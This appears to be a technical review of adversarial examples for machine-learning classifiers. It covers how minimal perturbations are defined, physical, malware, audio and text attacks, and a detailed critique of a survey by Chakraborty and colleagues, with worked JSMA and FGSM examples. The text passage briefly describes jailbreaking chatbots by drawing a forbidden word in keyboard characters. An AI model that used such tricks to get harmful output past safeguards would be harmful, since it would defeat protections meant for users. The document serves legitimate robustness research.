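Changing ε doesn't solve this problem, because a small ε excludes many changes that people would overlook, while a large one allows images that plainly show something else. How much a person notices also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to be suspicious.

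### What the minimum is still good for

*Wild Patterns* accepts that minimal perturbations are useful for studying a classifier's sensitivity. *Adversarial Examples* gives two reasons to study adversarial examples, which are that attackers might exploit them and that they suggest deep networks are not robust. The second reason applies even when there is no attacker.

The exact minimum is a worst-case measure of stability, but only for a single input and norm. The average over test images can be large even when one image has a tiny minimum, and an image with a large ℓ2 minimum may still be misclassified after a slight rotation.

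The minimum is also precisely defined once an evaluator has fixed the classifier, the input and the norm, whereas no formula determines whether an altered video is still enjoyable to watch. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors originally meant small ℓp changes as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. Images very close to a labelled one should keep its label, so researchers could test a model on new images without asking people to label them.

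Much of this hope has not worked out. The best defences train directly against the chosen norm, and their robustness has tended not to extend to other kinds of change. Evaluation has also been unreliable despite the precise definition, because the smallest change is so hard to find exactly. By 2018, Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their developers had reported.

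A precise definition of the attacker's options allows consistency checks. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a model seems more robust to a stronger attacker than to a weaker one. For example, a model can't be more accurate against an attacker who accepts any wrong class than against one who needs a specific wrong class. If it appears to be, the untargeted attack has missed errors. Such checks are much harder when the attacker's options are as vague as "anything that seems genuine".

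Another argument is that a classifier that fails under tiny changes can't be robust to an attacker with more freedom. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content can make invisible changes, so a classifier that fails under an invisible change also fails in the worst case against this attacker.

The argument holds as long as the attacker can make the tiny change. Someone with paint and stickers can't set each pixel of a car's camera image, and a malware author can't freely choose the values a detector measures. The argument also addresses only whether an error exists, not whether the attacker can find it. An attacker with six queries and no other access to the model may be more likely to succeed by drawing a crude line than by searching for a tiny perturbation.

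Nor does the argument work in reverse, as the MNIST defence showed when it resisted small changes but failed on altered backgrounds.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should either start from a realistic attacker or present work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning in general. Goodfellow adds that such basic research may later help security. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that their own examples are sketches, and although they found no system that an attacker could fool only with imperceptible changes, one may still exist. But researchers who claim a security benefit need at least one plausible case, and many of the papers Gilmer and colleagues examined had none.

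### What counts as small for signs, malware and text

An attacker who targets a physical object can alter only the object, and the change has to work at different distances and angles and in different lighting. Suppose a sticker pattern needs a printed strength of 0.12 to fool a car's classifier from 5 metres, 0.20 from 10 metres and 0.30 from 20 metres. A strength of 0.12 is enough for a single photograph taken from 5 metres, but the pattern needs 0.30 to work throughout the car's approach.

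One method, expectation over transformation, optimises the average result over many simulated views instead of the result for a single image. Eykholt and colleagues used black and white stickers to fool a road-sign classifier under varied conditions. Gilmer and colleagues describe the altered stop signs as far from subtle. The changes are small mainly in the ℓ0 sense, because the stickers cover only part of the sign.

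Early research on spam counted the words an attacker changed, which roughly matched a real constraint because the message had to stay readable. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some of this work from their criticism.

Malware has to keep working, so researchers often let the attacker add features, such as calls to particular functions, but not remove them. Suppose a linear detector gives a program a score of 1.8 and flags anything above zero. Removing one suspicious call would lower the score by 3, but the malware needs that call. Each harmless call the attacker adds lowers the score by 0.5, so the smallest change that evades the detector is four added calls instead of one removed call.

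Even the number of changed features may not reflect the attacker's effort. Malware authors can encrypt the harmful part and generate new decryption code for each copy. This may change many features with little effort, and Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that an attacker would try to keep that number low.

Features can also depend on one another. If an attacker adds packets to network traffic, for example, the total number of bytes must also rise. Vassilev and colleagues describe FENCE, an attack framework that preserves these dependencies, and a method by Sheatsley and colleagues that learns the rules and moves each example to a point that satisfies them. Both studies found that attacks designed for images often produce impossible data in these settings. A malware attacker must also turn a valid list of features into a working program, which Pierazzi and colleagues did for Android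 malware.

An attacker using audio can make a recording that sounds almost unchanged or one that people can't understand. Carlini and colleagues hid commands to voice assistants in unintelligible noise, while later work altered clean recordings so slightly that they remained 99% similar to the originals. Gilmer and colleagues note that which approach is less suspicious depends on where the device is. A brief burst of noise might attract much more attention in a quiet bedroom than on a busy street.

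Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, because every edit replaces, adds or removes a whole character or word. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from a sentence is a single edit that can reverse its meaning. Conversely, attackers have got harmful answers from chatbots by drawing a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The drawing takes many characters, but Vassilev and colleagues put the difference in meaning between it and the plain word at exactly zero.

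Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that adversarial problems are harder to define and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Part of the difficulty is that a minimal perturbation must, by definition, change the output from one class to another, but a chatbot can reword its answer after any edit to the question without making a mistake. An evaluator has to decide which answers count as failures before measuring how small a change produces one.

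## The survey by Chakraborty and colleagues and how it compares

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* defines the minimal perturbation in a general form that leaves the norm open and counts any wrong class as success. Chakraborty and four colleagues in India, the United States and Singapore posted the survey as a preprint in 2018, then published it in *CAAI Transactions on Intelligence Technology* in March 2021 as *A survey on adversarial attacks and defences*. The second half of the abstract barely changed, and in both versions they write that only a few strong countermeasures work in all attack scenarios.

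### What the preprint covers

The preprint describes three kinds of attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data. For example, randomly flipping 40% of the training labels was enough to degrade support vector machines, an older type of classifier. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. In an exploratory attack, the attacker probes the model to learn how it works or what data it was trained on.

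Exploratory attacks can reveal enough about a model to compute minimal perturbations. Chakraborty and colleagues describe how Tramèr and colleagues copied models through their public interfaces. A logistic-regression model with d inputs has d weights and one constant. If the service returns probabilities, each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 suitable queries recover the whole model. Suppose a two-input model's probabilities correspond to scores of −1 at (0, 0), 2 at (1, 0) and 3 at (0, 1). The score is then 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1, and the linear formula gives the exact minimal perturbation for any input without another query.

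The preprint classifies this attack inconsistently, as strict black-box in the text and as non-adaptive in an overview table. The attack is adaptive by Chakraborty and colleagues' own definitions, because the attacker chooses inputs and sees the model's outputs.

Chakraborty and colleagues also list generative adversarial networks (GANs) as an evasion attack. A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. An attacker can use a GAN, and the preprint includes an example, but a GAN is not in itself an attack on a classifier.

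### Two steps, repeated

For white-box attacks, Chakraborty and colleagues adopt a framework from *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), in which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced defensive distillation. The attacker repeats two steps until the attack succeeds:

1. Estimate how sensitive the model's output is to each input value.
2. Use these sensitivities to choose a perturbation, and add it to the input.

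FGSM and DeepFool both fit this description. In FGSM, the gradient is the first step and the signed change is the second. L-BFGS fits less well because its optimiser computes the whole perturbation, although Chakraborty and colleagues list it as a way to estimate sensitivity.

Papernot and colleagues want the total perturbation to be at least approximately minimal, but their loop stops at the first success and has no step that shrinks the result. FAB, DDN and FMN continue after a success and search for a smaller perturbation.

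The framework was also designed for targeted attacks. Papernot and colleagues minimise ‖δX‖ subject to F(X + δX) = Y*, where Y* is the class the attacker wants. Chakraborty and colleagues changed the condition to F(X + δX) ≠ F(X), so their Equation 1 is untargeted. However, they kept the earlier sentence that gives the goal as F(X*) = Y*, so their text still describes a targeted attack.

### The saliency-map attack

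Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had introduced their own attack, JSMA, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). Its first step computes the Jacobian, which holds the derivative of every class score with respect to every input value. Its second step turns the Jacobian into a saliency map, which rates each pixel by how much brightening it helps the target class t:

S(x, t)[i] = 0 if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0

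S(x, t)[i] = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ × |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ| otherwise

A pixel rates highly if brightening it raises the target's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes.

Suppose an image consists of four black pixels, and a classifier gives it scores of 5 for class A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The attacker wants the image classified as B. The table shows the Jacobian and the resulting saliency values.

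| Pixel | A | B (target) | C | A and C combined | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −5 | −1 | −2 | −7 | 0 |

Papernot and colleagues found that few single pixels met both conditions, so in their experiments they rated pairs, adding the two pixels' derivatives before multiplying. Pixels 3 and 4 each have a saliency of zero, but together they raise B by 5 and lower the others by 6, which gives the pair a saliency of 30. The next best pair, pixels 1 and 2, has a saliency of 20.

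The attack therefore turns pixels 3 and 4 white. If the derivatives stay constant, the scores become 2 for A, 5.5 for B and −3 for C, so the attack succeeds with two changed pixels. But turning only pixel 1 white would also have made B the winner, with scores of 3, 3.5 and 1, so the true ℓ0 minimum is one pixel. The attack misses it because it changes pixels in pairs and because the saliency value doesn't measure how far the target's score has to rise to overtake A's.

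On a real network, the attacker recomputes the Jacobian after each pair. Papernot and colleagues used derivatives of the logits, because softmax produces extreme derivatives. Their search never undoes a change, so a poor early choice stays in the final perturbation.

They tested the attack on LeNet, a small convolutional network, by trying to get each of 30,000 MNIST digits classified as each of the nine wrong digits, which made 270,000 attempts. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels. It reached the target class 97.10% of the time, and successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest targets, and 0, 8 and 9 were the easiest.

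These 32 pixels are an upper bound, and probably a loose one. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, their own ℓ0 attack changed half as many pixels as this one. Searching for pairs also takes much more computation on larger images. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, while a typical ImageNet photograph has about 11 billion pairs of input values, which helps explain why the attack failed on ImageNet in their tests.

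Papernot and colleagues also asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read the digits. Participants correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of those in which the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of those in which it had changed more. The researchers concluded that people can't perceive the perturbations. But they asked only whether each image was a digit and which one, so the results show that the digits stayed legible but don't show whether people could see the changes.

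Finally, they proposed a way to estimate, without running the attack, how hard a target is to reach. This "adversarial distance" is one minus the share of pixels with positive saliency in the original image, which is 0.5 in the example. A network's robustness is the lowest value over all images and targets. The estimate is quick to compute, but it doesn't measure the size of a perturbation. If A's initial score were 50 instead of 5, the adversarial distance would still be 0.5, even though changing all four pixels would no longer be enough to reach B.

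Chakraborty and colleagues reproduce the saliency formula correctly but change the procedure. In their account, the attacker changes pixels one at a time, in decreasing order of saliency, until the model misclassifies the image. The original experiments changed pixels in pairs and stopped when the model assigned the image to the attacker's chosen class.

### Errors in the account of L-BFGS and FGSM

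The preprint gives the L-BFGS problem as

arg minᵣ f(x + r) = l, subject to (x + r) ∈ D

where l is the target label and D is the set of valid inputs. The formula leaves out the quantity to minimise. Szegedy and colleagues minimised ‖r‖₂, with f(x + r) = l as a condition. Carlini and Wagner had already restated the problem correctly in 2016, using the squared length, which has the same minimiser.

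The survey's account of FGSM is further from the original paper. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the largest allowed change per pixel beforehand, so FGSM doesn't minimise any distance. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless present it as an efficient solution to Equation 1 and write that it minimises the Euclidean distance between the original and altered inputs.

The mistake about Euclidean distance comes from the defensive distillation paper, which makes the same claim in almost the same words. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) correctly states that, for a linear approximation, the gradient's sign is the best direction under an ℓ∞ limit and the gradient itself is best under ℓ2.

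The two directions can differ considerably. Suppose a two-class linear classifier with 784 inputs has a margin of 1, one weight of 1 and 783 weights of 0.01. Without pixel limits, the shortest perturbation that causes a misclassification has a Euclidean length of 0.96. The smallest successful FGSM perturbation changes every pixel by 0.113 and has a length of 3.17, more than three times as long.

Even choosing the smallest ε that works doesn't guarantee a minimal perturbation, because the search covers only one direction, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out. Chakraborty and colleagues could have found the right norm in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which they cite and which labels FGSM an untargeted ℓ∞ attack.

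None of the three basic methods that they describe in detail solves Equation 1 directly:

| Method | What counts as success | How it handles size |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | One chosen class | Approximately minimises ℓ2 length |
| FGSM | Any wrong class | Fixes the ℓ∞ size beforehand |
| Saliency map | One chosen class | Keeps the number of changed pixels low |

The preprint defines the untargeted minimum but does not describe a method designed to find it. Its overview of attacks cites DeepFool, which addressed the untargeted problem directly in 2015, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but gives an algorithm for neither.

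In the preprint, Chakraborty and colleagues include a fixed-budget problem when they discuss support vector machines, in which the attacker lowers the classifier's score as far as possible within a maximum distance. They don't explain how this differs from Equation 1. Their description of substitute models is more reliable, and their formula for generating new training images matches the method of Papernot and colleagues.

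### Which judgements on defences have held

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that no defence works against every attack, and that many defences reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Both judgements have held. Five years later, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) still listed training cost, accuracy on unaltered inputs and gradient masking among the challenges. Chakraborty and colleagues were also right that hiding a model's gradients offers little protection, since an attacker can train a substitute model.

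Their assessment of adversarial training is the most out of date. They describe it as useful only against examples made on the original model, and as easy to bypass by taking a random step before the usual attack. The training objective they give explains why:

αJ(x) + (1 − α)J(x + ε sign(∇J(x)))

The first term is the loss on the original image and the second is the loss on its FGSM version. Training can reduce the second term without making the network robust, by turning the gradient at each training image toward a harmless direction. A random step moves the attacker to an input where the gradient may be informative again.

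This criticism applies to training on single-step attacks. Madry and colleagues had already trained networks against PGD, a multi-step attack that is harder to mislead, but the preprint doesn't cite their work. Adversarially trained models now dominate RobustBench, and they also resist label-only attacks such as DPAttack much better than ordinary networks. The gains are partial and depend on the norm used in training.

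Chakraborty and colleagues also write that researchers lack the theoretical tools to show that a defence rules out a set of adversarial examples. This claim was too pessimistic even in 2018. In 2017, researchers had used Reluplex and the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues to prove such results for particular networks, but Chakraborty and colleagues mention neither these methods nor any certified defence. Verifiers have improved since, but large networks remain difficult to verify, so the criticism is still partly valid.

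Chakraborty and colleagues were right to reject defensive distillation, but gave an incomplete reason. They attribute its failure mainly to adversarial examples that transfer from other networks, but Carlini and Wagner had also broken it directly by using the logits.

Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation increased the average minimum number of input features an attacker had to change by 790% on MNIST and 556% on CIFAR-10. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner reduced the values entering the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. They reached the target class on 96.4% of MNIST images by changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37, close to the 32 that the saliency-map attack needed on an undefended network. The networks may differ in other ways, but most of the reported increase probably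 came from the original attack failing, not from the decision boundary moving farther from the images.

In the preprint, Chakraborty and colleagues call NULL labelling the most effective defence to date. The defender adds an extra class, NULL, and trains the network to put altered images in it. The training labels give NULL a higher probability as more pixels change, so the network learns to reject images with many changed pixels more firmly than images with few. The defence is therefore poorly suited to stopping an attacker who minimises the number of changed pixels. It was also designed to stop adversarial examples from transferring between models, and success at that doesn't show that it would stop an attacker who can compute the defended network's gradients.

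Chakraborty and colleagues correctly say that feature squeezing can reduce accuracy. This defence simplifies each input, for example by reducing the number of brightness levels, so that small changes disappear. In the earlier example, an input of 0.30 changes class at 0.42. If the system first rounds every value to 0 or 1, the boundary moves to 0.5 and the minimal perturbation grows from 0.12 to 0.20. But an unaltered input of 0.45 now gets the other class, so accuracy may fall. An attacker who knows about the rounding can also search for the new minimal perturbation.

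### Other surveys

One aim of the preprint was to cover more than computer vision, the subject of Akhtar and Mian's *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Several surveys from the same period overlap with the preprint, including Yuan and colleagues' *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and Xu and colleagues' *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Among the others, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) set out to describe adversarial examples completely, including why they exist, and Huang and colleagues covered attacks alongside verification and testing. The table compares these surveys with two recent ones, the NIST classification by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) and the review of transfer attacks by Wang and colleagues (2026).

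| Survey | Scope | Definition or formula | Targeted attacks | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Exploratory, evasion and poisoning attacks; defences | Smallest change to any other class, norm left open | A separate goal, but mixed into the untargeted definition | L-BFGS, FGSM, saliency maps, substitute models |
| *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* | Computer vision | Shortest ℓ2 change that produces a given label | Part of the formula | L-BFGS and other attacks on image classifiers |
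| *Adversarial Examples* | Deep learning | Small and large changes matter equally for security | Chosen class in attacks on groups of networks | Includes attacks on several networks at once |
| Serban, Poll and Visser | Causes, implications, attacks, defences, transfer | Inputs made to fool a model | Definition allows either goal | Catalogue of attacks and defences |
| *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* | Images, graphs, text | Closest valid image under ℓ2 with a chosen label | Part of the formula | L-BFGS for images, plus attacks on graphs and text |
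| Huang and colleagues | Verification, testing, attacks, defences, interpretability | For FGSM, a higher loss within a fixed ℓ∞ limit | A later extension of FGSM | Attacks and verifiers |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Attacks on predictive and generative AI | Forced wrong outputs are integrity violations | Distinguished only for individual methods | Attacks on images, malware detectors and chatbots |
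| Wang and colleagues | Transfer attacks on image classifiers | Misclassification within a fixed ℓ∞ budget | Tested separately | Ensembles, image transformations, trained generators |

Equation 1 is the only formula in the table that expresses the untargeted minimum without fixing the norm. The L-BFGS formulas in Akhtar and Mian and in Xu and colleagues are less general but match the method they describe. Other surveys also contain small errors. For example, Huang and colleagues write that FGSM moves against the gradient of the cost function, although in their formula it correctly moves along the gradient.

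Both recent surveys give the minimal perturbation a smaller role. Vassilev and colleagues organise attacks by the attacker's goal, and Wang and colleagues fix the perturbation budget to compare success rates. AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* are more useful than any survey in the table for information on algorithms that search for minimal perturbations, because they test these algorithms under equal computing budgets.
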